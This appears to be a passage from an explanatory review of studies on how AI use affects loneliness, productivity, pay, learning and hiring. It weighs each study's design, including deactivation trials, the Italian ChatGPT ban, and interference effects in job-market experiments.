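Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, applied the method to AI to learn how practical use, such as drafting emails or looking things up, affects people's social lives. AI might save people time that they then spend with friends, or it might replace the people they would otherwise have asked for help. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, found that adopting AI substantially increased leisure browsing at home, so saved time doesn't necessarily go to friends.

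The researchers recruited 625 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All of them used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and had been using it for at least a month. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in their past conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Between May and July 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day.

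A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each participant's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. The researchers relied on participants to report using other assistants on a phone. Of those who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group kept to their assigned break.

The table shows the main differences between the groups. The intervals are approximate, calculated from the published p-values.

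| Outcome | Two weeks without AI, compared with one day (SD) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.19 to −0.01 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.34 |
| Social support | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| People met or spoken to each day | 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.26 |
| Daily time spent socializing | 0.13 | −0.01 to 0.27 |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | −0.20 to 0.11 |

Emotional state and general well-being did not change detectably. The abstract describes the increase in time spent socializing as significant, but the interval for the average increase includes zero. The evidence is clearer that the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks.

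Zhao and colleagues conclude that people did not socialize more at the expense of work. The evidence for this is weak, because the interval for working time includes a sizeable fall and because they measured hours worked rather than how much people got done. Someone who writes reports twice as fast with ChatGPT could work the same hours without it and finish half as many.

Two weeks after the break, when everyone could use AI again, loneliness was still 0.16 SD lower in the two-week group (interval roughly 0.03 to 0.30). People in that group also felt more competent and autonomous. They said they were using AI less than the control group, but the ChatGPT records of the 326 people who shared them showed no detectable difference. If they had gone back to their old usage, something else must have kept loneliness down, such as a revived habit of calling friends. Alternatively, they may have reported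 the benefits they thought a break should have.

### Did people replace the chatbot with friends?

Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues instead of using AI. But only 7.7% of the written answers from the two-week group mentioned going to people for something they would have sought from AI. If those people accounted for the whole average fall in loneliness of 0.10 SD, they would have had to improve by 0.10 / 0.077, or about 1.3 SD, on average, which is implausibly large. Others may have done the same without mentioning it. In 9.2% of answers, participants gave another explanation, that less time on a device left them with more free time or fewer distractions.

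The researchers also found that changes in socializing after one week statistically accounted for part of the fall in loneliness by the end of the experiment. This is weaker evidence than the main result because they did not randomize socializing itself, and the same limit applies to the role of better sleep in the Mindsurf trial.

Loneliness fell more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, which fits the idea that established users have rearranged their lives around it. But the amount of time people normally spent with AI each day made no detectable difference. That doesn't fit the explanation well, because someone who uses AI for three hours a day would seem to have more to regain than someone who uses it for 15 minutes.

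A trial that had people use AI instead of taking it away found effects in the same direction. Fortune (2026) reported that after a month of typing personal stories to a chatbot, participants were lonelier and spent less time with friends and family than a control group.

### Who joined, who stayed and what they earned

Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could join the trial by Zhao and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues state this condition but don't discuss how it affects the result. The comparison between the two groups is still fair, but the people who benefit most from AI are likely to be missing, as in METR's second trial.

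The researchers gave the control group a one-day break partly to prevent unequal dropout, but 85.9% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the control group. Control participants could earn their bonus in a day and perhaps saw less reason to continue.

Zhao and colleagues adjusted statistically for participants who dropped out. Their main method uses the answers people gave before they left, and a second gives more weight to those who stayed but resembled those who left. The two methods gave similar estimates, but both assume that the recorded information explains who dropped out. If some control participants stopped answering because they were busy with friends, and nothing in their earlier answers showed it, the control group would appear lonelier than it was.

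Equalizing dropout would mean removing about 13.5% of the two-week group's finishers. If these were the least lonely people in the group, and scores followed a bell curve, removing them would raise the group's average loneliness by roughly 0.25 SD, more than twice the measured effect. Dropout is unlikely to have been that selective, but an effect of 0.10 SD could disappear under much milder assumptions.

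Participants also knew whether they had lost ChatGPT for two weeks. The researchers hoped that giving both groups a break would make the study's purpose harder to guess, but people who gave up AI and reported every day how many people they met may well have guessed it. The lack of change in emotional state is somewhat reassuring, because people trying to please the researchers would probably have reported better moods too.

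The difference in payments is harder to dismiss. Participants in the two-week group earned an $80 bonus if they complied, compared with $5.71 in the control group. The daily rate was the same, but an extra $74 could pay for several evenings out or make people feel better about the study. Zhao and colleagues don't discuss this. A future trial could pay the control group $80 to give up something unrelated for two weeks, such as a shopping website.

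The trial was also small for the effect it found. The researchers recruited enough people to detect a difference of 0.3 SD, three times the fall in loneliness they observed. Surveying everyone repeatedly made the estimate more precise than a single comparison would have, but the estimate still had to reach about 0.09 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, a trial this precise would find a significant fall only about one time in five, and its estimate would then be at least 1.8 times the true effect.

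Zhao and colleagues named loneliness as a main outcome in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely. They departed from their plan by analyzing all five surveys instead of only the first and last, but they report that an analysis closer to the plan gave estimates of similar size and direction. OpenAI helped pay the participants through a research grant, but it had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish, and the result is not favorable to its product.

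The trial does not establish whether AI worsens loneliness by more than the harm margin of 0.10 SD. A small social harm is plausible, and a trial with several thousand people could establish whether it is real.

### The price of giving up AI

While Zhao and colleagues looked for benefits of stopping AI use, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and elsewhere, estimated what people think they would lose. In March 2026, the team asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum of money. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The smallest sum a person would take is their *willingness to accept*.

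A yes or no to one offer doesn't reveal anyone's exact price, so the researchers fitted a curve to the answers of the whole sample:

share who accept $p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b ln p))

The data determine *a* and *b*. On the resulting curve, half the users would accept a price of about $11 a month, which is the median. The mean was much higher, at $124.50, because a minority value AI very highly. The mean is calculated by adding up the share who would refuse at every price from zero to $500. It leaves out any value above $500, although about 12% of people offered that amount turned it down. Multiplying the mean by 12 months and 115 million users gives $172 billion a year.

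These offers were hypothetical, and people may answer differently when they actually have to give up their chatbot. The payment in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, about $170 a month, was well above the median and the mean. It would therefore attract many users, but not those who value their chatbot most.

A product can be worth money to its users and still cost them something they did not count. The price they ask reflects only the benefits and costs they notice:

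price asked = noticed benefits − noticed costs

net benefit = price asked + unnoticed benefits − unnoticed costs

For example, a woman might value ChatGPT's help at $30 a month and the nuisance of checking it for mistakes at $5, so she would ask for $25 a month to give it up. Before she had it, she called her brother for recipes and computer advice. They now speak less, and she hasn't connected this with ChatGPT. If the lost calls were worth $10 a month to her, she is $15 better off with ChatGPT, not $25. If they were worth $40, she is $15 worse off, yet she would still refuse $20 a month to give it up.

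In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten heavy users in South Korea tried to work for four days without AI. They thought they would burden other people by asking for help, and one feared looking like a "finger princess" or "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who asks questions they could easily look up. When they had to ask, some found people more helpful than the AI. Users can easily miss what they lose by asking ChatGPT instead of a person, because each decision to do so is sensible. ChatGPT answers at once and doesn't interrupt anyone. Users may also overestimate how much they bother others.

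In the Facebook trial, people valued Facebook less after deactivating it, which is some evidence that a break can change what people think a product is worth. Allcott and colleagues took this as a sign that the usual measures may overstate the benefit to users. The break may instead have changed people's habits, so that they wanted Facebook less without having been wrong about its earlier value. Researchers could ask AI users, before and after a break, how much they would have to be paid to go without the AI for a time, and ask those who named a lower price afterwards what they had learned.

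Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their estimate does not fully measure welfare because it leaves out effects such as "digital addiction" and lost expertise. It may also be too low, because a year without AI could be more than 12 times as bad as a month without it. Some of the price people put on AI may reflect a fear of falling behind others who use it. One of the Korean participants said, "you're the only one losing out if you don't".

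These results don't mean that most people should give up AI. Zhao and colleagues consider giving it up completely neither practical nor desirable, and they recommend designing assistants that encourage contact between people. Their trial measured a possible harm of AI but not how much useful work AI did for its users.

### Why a break is not a life without AI

A deactivation experiment compares two similar groups of long-term AI users, one that stops using AI and one that continues. To learn whether AI has benefited these users overall, researchers would need to compare how they have fared with how they would have fared if they had never started. The two comparisons can give different answers, even in a perfect trial.

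A trial that takes AI away for a short time could miss some of its value, because people can postpone work until the break ends. Participants in the study by Oh and colleagues put tasks off until they could use AI again, and accepted lower standards in the meantime. One stopped polishing emails to a professor. Another said they would not have taken part if they had had a coding assignment due that week. The study had only ten participants and no control group, so it can't be used to estimate how common such behavior is. If a worker postpones tasks that would take six hours without AI, then does them in two hours with AI after the break, a survey of working time during the break will show no loss. Someone permanently without AI would have had to spend the six hours or drop the tasks.

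A break from AI can also make it look more valuable than it has been. A junior developer in the Korean study described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug" and blamed this on copying code back and forth without fully understanding it. Taking AI away from someone like him shows how much he now depends on it, but if he had never used it, he might have learned to find the bug himself.

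By contrast, the trial may understate the social cost of using ChatGPT. If two years of using it have caused some friendships to lapse, two weeks without it may not be enough to revive them. The widening gap in daily contact is consistent with this. But people may also make a special effort to see friends during the two weeks and stop once the novelty wears off. If so, a longer break would bring a smaller gain.

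The people around the participants also keep using AI. One student in South Korea reported that even a professor had said to use a language model to get paperwork over with. If nobody in the lab had AI, the professor would presumably expect the paperwork to take longer.

Researchers could answer some of these questions by randomly varying the length of the break and continuing to ask participants about their work after it ends. But at $40 a week, six months without AI would cost $1,040 per person, and people whose jobs depend on AI would be even less likely to sign up.

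## Rollouts, bans and outages studied without random assignment

Few researchers can afford to pay people to give up AI for six months, but they can study natural experiments, in which an employer, a government or a software fault determines who has AI, sometimes for thousands of people at once. Because access wasn't assigned at random, researchers need another reason to believe that the people with AI and the people without it would otherwise have fared alike.

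### Comparing changes instead of levels

Suppose a company gives an AI tool to one of its two customer-support sites.

| | Cases an hour before | Cases an hour after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site with the AI | 2.0 | 2.4 | +0.4 |
| Site without it | 2.0 | 2.1 | +0.1 |

The difference-in-differences method, familiar from the trial across 19 universities, subtracts one change from the other:

effect = (2.4 − 2.0) − (2.1 − 2.0) = 0.3 cases an hour

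The second site's gain of 0.1 is an estimate of the effect of everything else that changed in the meantime, such as easier questions from customers. Without random assignment, the result depends on the assumption that both sites would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Economists call this assumption *parallel trends*, and no one can check it directly.

Now suppose the company chose the first site because it was already improving. It had gone from 1.7 to 2.0 cases an hour over the previous period, while the other site had gone from 1.9 to 2.0. If both had kept improving at the same rate, the first site would have reached 2.3 without AI. The true effect would then be 0.1, a third of the estimate.

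Researchers look for this problem by applying the same calculation to earlier periods. Here it would give an "effect" of 0.2 before the AI arrived, which is a clear warning. But the check can miss a difference that begins at the same time as the AI. If the company chose a site because a better manager was about to start there, the earlier figures would look fine.

### Customer-support agents who got AI in turn

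In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines. Mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, the company introduced a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3 that suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Only two people gave the three-hour training session, so agents on the same team started at different times, and the budget ran out before everyone was trained.

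Agents with the tool resolved 2.5 cases an hour, and agents who never got it resolved 1.7. Much of that gap existed beforehand, since the agents who later got the tool were already resolving 2.0. When the researchers compared each agent with their own past and adjusted for the month and time in the job, the gain was 0.30 cases an hour, or 15%.

At the American company, cases per hour rose 36% for the least skilled fifth of agents. The most skilled fifth had no detectable gain in cases per hour, solved a slightly smaller share of their cases, and had slightly less satisfied customers. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found a similar split. The weakest agents responded about 12% faster and the best about 9% slower.

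Output rose among strong, middling and weak agents. If part of the weaker agents' gain had been a natural recovery from a few bad months, the best agents' output should have fallen.

The main rival explanation for the gain is that managers, who decided which agents got the tool first, picked those who were about to improve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the date when the tool first reached each agent's company, office and team, which depends much less on a manager's opinion of that agent. The estimate rose to 0.55, so favoritism towards individuals probably doesn't explain the gain. However, the estimate includes any benefit of the training session. The company had also run a randomized pilot with about 50 agents, but the researchers had no data on its control group.

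The agents' share of the gain is less clear. Managers estimated that performance bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay, so faster agents may have earned more, but the researchers had no pay records. They did find that customers were more polite and fewer new agents quit, which suggests that the job became more bearable.

### When the tool went down

The tool occasionally stopped working for a few minutes to a few hours. On September 10, 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle. Agents had to keep working without suggestions, so the outages were in effect unplanned tests of how they performed unassisted.

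During outages, agents' chats were 15% to 25% shorter than before they got the tool. If agents had merely come to rely on it, their chats should have been at least as long as before. The reduction was small when an outage came after one month of use and larger after three months. It appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. This fits the idea that agents learned by trying the suggested replies and seeing how customers reacted.

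The evidence is still thin because outages were rare, which makes the estimates imprecise, and customers may have brought different problems at those times. Oddly, chats shortened by more during outages than when the tool was working (10% to 15%). The researchers could measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem, and an agent without suggestions might give up sooner. A few hours without the tool can't show how much agents would remember after a year.

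### Pay and hours in Danish records

The workplace trials provided little evidence on whether employees share in the gains from AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied this in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, using Danish surveys linked to official monthly records of pay and hours. The latest survey, in late 2024, drew responses from about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, such as accounting, journalism, teaching and software development.

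Chatbot users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor had such encouragement. Users without encouragement earned about 4% more than that same group. But both gaps existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and AI did not widen either one afterwards. Two years on, the records show no benefit to users' pay, and the confidence intervals rule out average effects on pay or recorded hours larger than 2% in either direction. People who used chatbots every day, or who said they saved more than an hour a day, had no detectable gain either.

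Among users who saved time, 85% said they spent it on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. Employers may therefore have received most of the gain, as expected when salaries and hours are fixed. Users may also have overestimated the time they saved, as the developers in METR's first trial did. Or workers may have benefited in ways that payroll records don't measure, such as more enjoyable work.

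Users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation since ChatGPT's release. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other employed Danes. Chatbots may have helped them get better jobs, but people often change jobs for higher pay, and someone new to a job has more reason to ask a chatbot for help.

Users' pay was already rising slightly faster than non-users' before ChatGPT, so a later difference in pay could partly reflect that earlier trend. Humlum and Vestergaard subtracted the trend, which is reasonable if it would have continued without ChatGPT.

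A comparison of users and non-users also can't detect an effect that both groups share. If AI lowered the pay of every office clerk by 3%, the difference in pay between clerks who used it and clerks who didn't would still be zero. Economists call this problem the *missing intercept*. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such an effect was large, because the 11 occupations together kept a steady 20% share of all Danish hours and earnings, and almost all non-users said AI had not affected their pay. They found that employment fell among young workers in the exposed occupations, as it did in the United States, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

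The records end in December 2024, when most users did not open a chatbot every day and few had AI agents that could finish a task alone. They are good evidence about early chatbots but weak evidence about how AI affects pay now.

### One ban and conflicting answers

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it was officially unavailable there for four weeks. A sudden ban affects eager and reluctant users at the same time, so researchers don't have to explain why some people adopted AI and others didn't.

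Several teams studied the ban and reached conflicting conclusions. They used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, which records the time of every change. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced its first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), with a larger analysis that reached a different conclusion. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied a longer period and reached a third conclusion.

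| Analysis | GitHub users | Period | Effect of the ban on Italians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Over 8,000 professionals | Days around the ban | Output fell by about half for two working days, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, later version | Over 36,000 | Four working days before and four after | No overall change in output; less experienced users produced more |
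| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | 16 weeks | Output fell by 6.4%, mainly among less experienced users |

In the later version, less experienced users were about two percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, compared with a usual rate of 23%. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been wasting novices' time with faulty code whose errors they couldn't easily spot. Bonabi and colleagues reply that software takes weeks to write and test, so a few days are too short to judge. That could explain a delayed loss, but not why the same kind of user would gain at first.

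Other differences between the studies may matter as much. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italians with Austrian, French and Spanish users and measured whether each person produced anything on a given day. Bonabi and colleagues compared them with French and Portuguese users and counted how much each person did in a week. A programmer who works on more days but makes fewer changes overall would look more productive in the first study and less productive in the second.

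The large numbers of users make both results look more certain than they are, because only one country had a ban. Anything else that affected programmers in Italy but not in the comparison countries during those weeks becomes part of the estimate. Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated their calculation for the week before Easter 2022, when there was no ban, and found no similar pattern. This makes a regular holiday effect less likely but doesn't rule out a one-off event in 2023.

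Italians also still had some access to AI during the ban. Searches for software that hides a user's location jumped within days, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, remained available. The studies therefore compare easy access to ChatGPT with more difficult access, which would tend to make any effect smaller.

Financial analysts allow a closer comparison because Italian and foreign analysts often cover the same company. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts of the same firm, and that forecasts became less accurate. The drop was larger among analysts whose earlier reports seemed to be partly AI-written. Some other event that affected Italian analysts in general would not easily produce that pattern.

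### Problems that a chatbot can and can't easily answer

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) compared types of mathematics problem instead of groups of people, using ten years of records from ALEKS, an American learning website. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds. A graph problem is much harder to give to a chatbot because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students changed for reasons unrelated to AI, such as poorer preparation, their work on both types should have changed similarly.

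After ChatGPT's release, students spent less and less time on word problems relative to graph problems. Over 11 quarters, the relative time fell by 26.9% among college students, 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. On a related placement test that more than 400 American colleges use, unsupervised students also sped up on word problems, while supervised students did not. This difference is hard to explain except by AI use.

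To see whether students also knew less, the researchers analyzed 6,698 answers to randomly chosen questions in supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems (interval 2% to 44%). If 60% of students would have solved a problem before, a drop of that size means about 53% would solve it. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

This reversal is strong evidence that students used AI during unsupervised tests. Rismanchian and colleagues treat it as strong evidence against other explanations, but it is weaker evidence about why supervised students did worse, which could have a separate cause. The data on answers begin only in mid-2020, and many students who took the test in 2024 had first learned algebra during the pandemic. If disrupted lessons harmed their ability to solve word problems more than their ability to read graphs, their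 scores would show the same decline without any AI.

The researchers also didn't observe who used AI, and the website's learners and the placement test's takers were different groups. So they can't show that a student who copied answers in practice later failed the test. The Turkish trial makes that link more believable, since randomly assigned access to a plain chatbot lowered exam scores there. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

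### Endoscopists before and after

Customer-support agents apparently improved even when their tool was off. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that 19 experienced endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera, instead did worse without AI after it was introduced at their four Polish centers. The AI points out possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study compared only examinations done without the AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

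Sánchez reports that the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterward. The confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If AI caused the drop, the endoscopists may have become used to waiting for the software to point things out.

This is a before-and-after comparison, with no comparison group whose change the researchers could subtract. Sánchez notes that a trend over time, the season, or a different mix of patients could also explain the result. If detection at similar centers without AI had fallen by four points over the same months, the estimate would shrink from six points to two. The first Penda study had a comparison group, the clinicians who couldn't see the alerts.

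Beginners may respond differently from experienced doctors. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists trained with AI to those trained in the usual way, and concluded that AI training improved the quality of later examinations. But the study included only six people, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

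### A trial imitated with survey data

When there is no rollout or ban to study, researchers can still compare people who use AI with people who don't. In *target trial emulation*, they write down the trial they would have liked to run, including who could join, what each group would do and when they would measure the outcome, then follow that plan with existing data. They use statistics instead of random assignment to make the groups similar.

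One way to make frequent AI users comparable to other people in a survey is to weight both groups. Suppose 30% of younger adults use AI often, but 10% of older adults do. A researcher can count each younger frequent user as 1/0.30, or about 3.3 people, and each older one as 1/0.10, or 10 people. The frequent users then have the same mix of ages as the whole sample. The researcher also weights the people who don't use AI often to match the whole sample, and adjusts both groups for every other characteristic the survey recorded.

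In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) emulated a trial using a survey of American adults between June 2024 and January 2025, comparing people who used generative AI at least several times a week with people who used it less. At follow-up, frequent users scored 0.18 points better on a 27-point depression scale, with an interval from 0.94 better to 0.59 worse. The study therefore shows no benefit from frequent use. It also shows no harm on average, if worsening by less than one point counts as harmless.

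Weighting can't balance differences that the survey didn't measure. Someone who has just found an interesting job may start using AI for it and feel better because of the job itself, which could hide a harmful effect of AI. Dropout is a larger worry, because only 3,109 of the 19,099 people answered the later survey. If the people whom AI had made most unhappy were the least likely to answer it, the estimated effect would be too favorable.

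The timing is also a problem because the frequent users were already using AI often at the first survey. If AI had made some of them depressed a year earlier, their scores would have been high at both surveys and would show no change. A trial that gave AI to new users would detect that harm. Perlis and colleagues say that harm to vulnerable people remains possible, but conclude that AI is unlikely to increase depression in most American adults. That conclusion may be true, but these data cannot establish it.

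### A large sample doesn't replace a lottery

These studies cover people and periods that trials seldom cover. The Danish records span two years of pay in 11 occupations, and the ALEKS records span a decade of schoolwork. The Italian ban did not depend on volunteers, so it also affected people who would never give up ChatGPT for $40 a week. Most of the agents, students and programmers also had no reason to change their behavior for a researcher.

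A confidence interval accounts only for chance, and more data cannot correct a comparison between groups that would have differed anyway. Suppose chatbots raised Danish users' pay by 3%, but those users would otherwise have fallen 3% behind non-users. The estimated effect would be zero, and surveying ten times as many workers would narrow the interval around zero without bringing the estimate closer to 3%.

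del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that natural experiments generally find smaller productivity gains than field experiments. Ordinary workplaces may make poorer use of AI than workplaces in a trial. The comparison groups in natural experiments may also use more AI than researchers realize, as Italians did during the ban.

Employers could often remove this doubt with little extra effort. The software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied had too few trainers to give everyone the tool at once, so most agents had to wait anyway. If the company had assigned training sessions by lottery instead of letting managers decide the order, the same records would have come from a randomized trial with thousands of agents.

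## Experiments on people affected by other people's AI use

A randomized trial can give a misleading estimate of an AI system's effect when the people in the trial affect one another. Comparing the people who got the AI with those who didn't measures its effect only if each person's outcome doesn't depend on who else got it. Statisticians call this assumption *no interference*. It is reasonable for a pill that lowers a patient's blood pressure, but it fails when the people in the trial compete with one another.

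Suppose 100 people apply for 10 jobs, and researchers give a random half of them an AI system that improves their applications. Seven of the 50 with AI (14%) get a job, compared with three of the 50 without it (6%), so the trial measures a gain of 8 percentage points. But if nobody had used AI, 10% would have found a job, so the AI raised its users' chances by 4 points and lowered everyone else's by 4. If all 100 applicants get AI, there are still only 10 jobs, so the average gain is zero.

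A larger trial would find the same 8 points. That figure is useful to an applicant deciding whether to use AI when half the others do, but it would badly mislead a government considering giving AI to every job seeker. Competition pushes the groups in a trial apart and can create the appearance of a benefit, unlike contamination between clinicians, which makes the groups more alike and can hide a real one.

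### Randomizing the share as well as the people

To detect this problem, researchers need some places where nobody gets the help. Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, included such places in a trial of job counseling for young French graduates. For each of 235 local labor markets, they randomly chose what share of eligible job seekers would be offered intensive counseling (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), and then randomly chose which job seekers would get the offer.

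Let Y(1, *s*) be the average outcome of people with the offer when a share *s* of their market has it, and Y(0, *s*) the average outcome of their neighbors without it. An ordinary trial measures only the first of these quantities:

difference within a market = Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)

spillover on people without the offer = Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0)

effect of offering it to everyone = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

J-PAL's *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France* reports the results for nearly 30,000 job seekers after eight months. The table shows them alongside the invented example, in percentage points.

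| Comparison | AI example | French counseling |
|---|---|---|
| People with the offer and their neighbors without it | +8 | +2.5 |
| Neighbors without the offer and people in untouched markets | −4 | −2.1 |
| People with the offer and people in untouched markets | +4 | +0.4 |

The last French figure is too small to distinguish from zero. An ordinary trial, which compares people offered counseling with neighbors who weren't, would have shown a gain of 2.5 percentage points, but most of that gap came from the neighbors' loss. After twelve months, the gap had disappeared. In very competitive job markets, people without the offer were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have long-term work than people in markets where no one was offered counseling.

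Only 35% of those offered a place enrolled, and J-PAL suggests that the other 65% also lost jobs to the enrollees. If they lost the same 2.1 points as their neighbors, the enrollees must have gained about 5 points, since 0.35 × 5.0 − 0.65 × 2.1 ≈ 0.4. The usual complier calculation gives 2.5 / 0.35, or about 7 points, because it includes the neighbors' loss in the enrollees' gain.

This design needs many markets that hardly affect one another, and its precision depends more on the number of markets than on the number of people. An online job platform could treat each type of work as a market, for example by offering AI help to a quarter of new translators and three quarters of new web designers. The hiring experiments described below randomized individual job seekers or employers, so they can't use this method to tell whether AI help creates an overall gain or only shifts benefits from some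 people to others.

### Clearer résumés

The largest of these experiments tested help with writing. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, studied nearly half a million people joining an online market for freelance work. For a random half, software suggested corrections to the spelling, grammar and style of the profile that serves as a résumé. The experiment ran in mid-2021, so the tool was not a chatbot and couldn't write a résumé by itself.

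The same researchers' 2023 preprint reports that about 3.1% of newcomers in the control group found work within a month. Newcomers with the software were 8% more likely to do so (interval 3% to 13%). The difference is about a quarter of a percentage point, or about 240 more people finding work among the roughly 97,000 analyzed in the AI group.

The researchers acknowledge that the trial doesn't show whether those 240 people took work from somebody else. They expect little displacement because newcomers compete with the many established freelancers on the site. This is a good reason to trust the 8% as the gain to one newcomer, since few of any lost jobs would have belonged to the control group, but a weaker reason to think that few jobs were lost, since the losses may have fallen on established freelancers, whom the trial didn't follow. The researchers suggest that some displacement of this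 kind might be welcome, because newcomers find it hard to get started.

Whether such gains add up to an overall benefit depends partly on why employers like good writing. On what the researchers call the "clarity view", a well-written résumé helps an employer understand what an applicant can do, which leads to better choices and perhaps to hires that wouldn't otherwise have happened. On the "signaling view", good writing is itself evidence of ability, so employers can no longer use it to judge applicants once software gives it to everyone.

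If the signaling view were right, employers should have been disappointed in the people they hired from the AI group. Their private ratings averaged 8.84 out of 10 for that group and 8.835 for the control group, which the researchers take as support for the clarity view. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because only about 7% of the AI group's hires were extra hires due to the software. If employers had rated those workers a full point lower, the group's average would have dropped by 0.07, which is within the margin of error of 0.10. The preprint reports an 80% chance of detecting extra hires who were 0.2 SD worse, which is hard to reconcile with that arithmetic.

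### Job posts that took less effort

AI can also help employers at the expense of applicants. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) studied an online job market that, in mid-2023, offered a random group of first-time employers a first draft of their job post. The employer described the job in a sentence or two, and GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. Employers who received the offer were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but they did not make more hires.

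According to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, three quarters of employers accepted the offer of an AI-written draft, and most of those published it unedited. The posts were 15% less likely to lead to a hire. Some employers were only curious about who was available and would not have written a post themselves. The drafts were also vaguer, asking for an experienced go-getter where an employer might have asked for four years of Python. Applicants had treated a long, detailed post as a sign that the employer was serious, but such posts were no longer a sign of this when AI could write them.

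An earlier draft, *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), reports that posts in the AI group attracted 106,565 more applications. Wiles and Horton estimate that the loss to job seekers per post was six times the value of the time employers saved. The experiment measured posts, applications and hires, but the loss was calculated and depends on the value placed on people's time. A rough check gives a similar ratio. If about half the employers were in the AI group, each post drew about four extra applications. If each application took five minutes, applicants spent a total of 20 minutes for every three or so that an employer saved.

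This trial also has an interference problem, because job seekers have limited time and may have sent some of the extra applications in place of ones to employers in the control group. If so, the AI wasted less of their time in total than the comparison suggests. The 2024 draft also has a theoretical model in which easier writing attracts less serious employers and makes serious ones careless. The model explains the results, but the experiment didn't randomize seriousness or care.

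### Cover letters that told employers less

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found the signaling problem on the applicants' side. It used records of coding jobs on Freelancer.com, another online job market, rather than an experiment. A language model scored how closely each written application matched the job.

Before language models came into wide use, making an application one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as asking for $26 less, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had reason to value tailoring because it took effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to complete the job. Once language models were widely used, employers were willing to pay much less for a tailored application, and it no longer predicted that the worker would finish. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, the better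 tailored ones had taken less effort.

A skilled programmer who still writes every application by hand is therefore worse off when other applicants use AI. To estimate the size of the effect, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written applications. Workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers gained less than 1%, because lower wages more than made up for weaker workers.

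Those percentages are predictions from a model fitted to data from before language models. This separates the effect of losing the letters as a signal from AI's other effects on programming work. But once the letters stop being useful, employers in the simulation can judge applicants only by their prices and profiles. Many real employers will set a short test or hold an interview, so the simulation may exaggerate the lasting effect on who gets hired.

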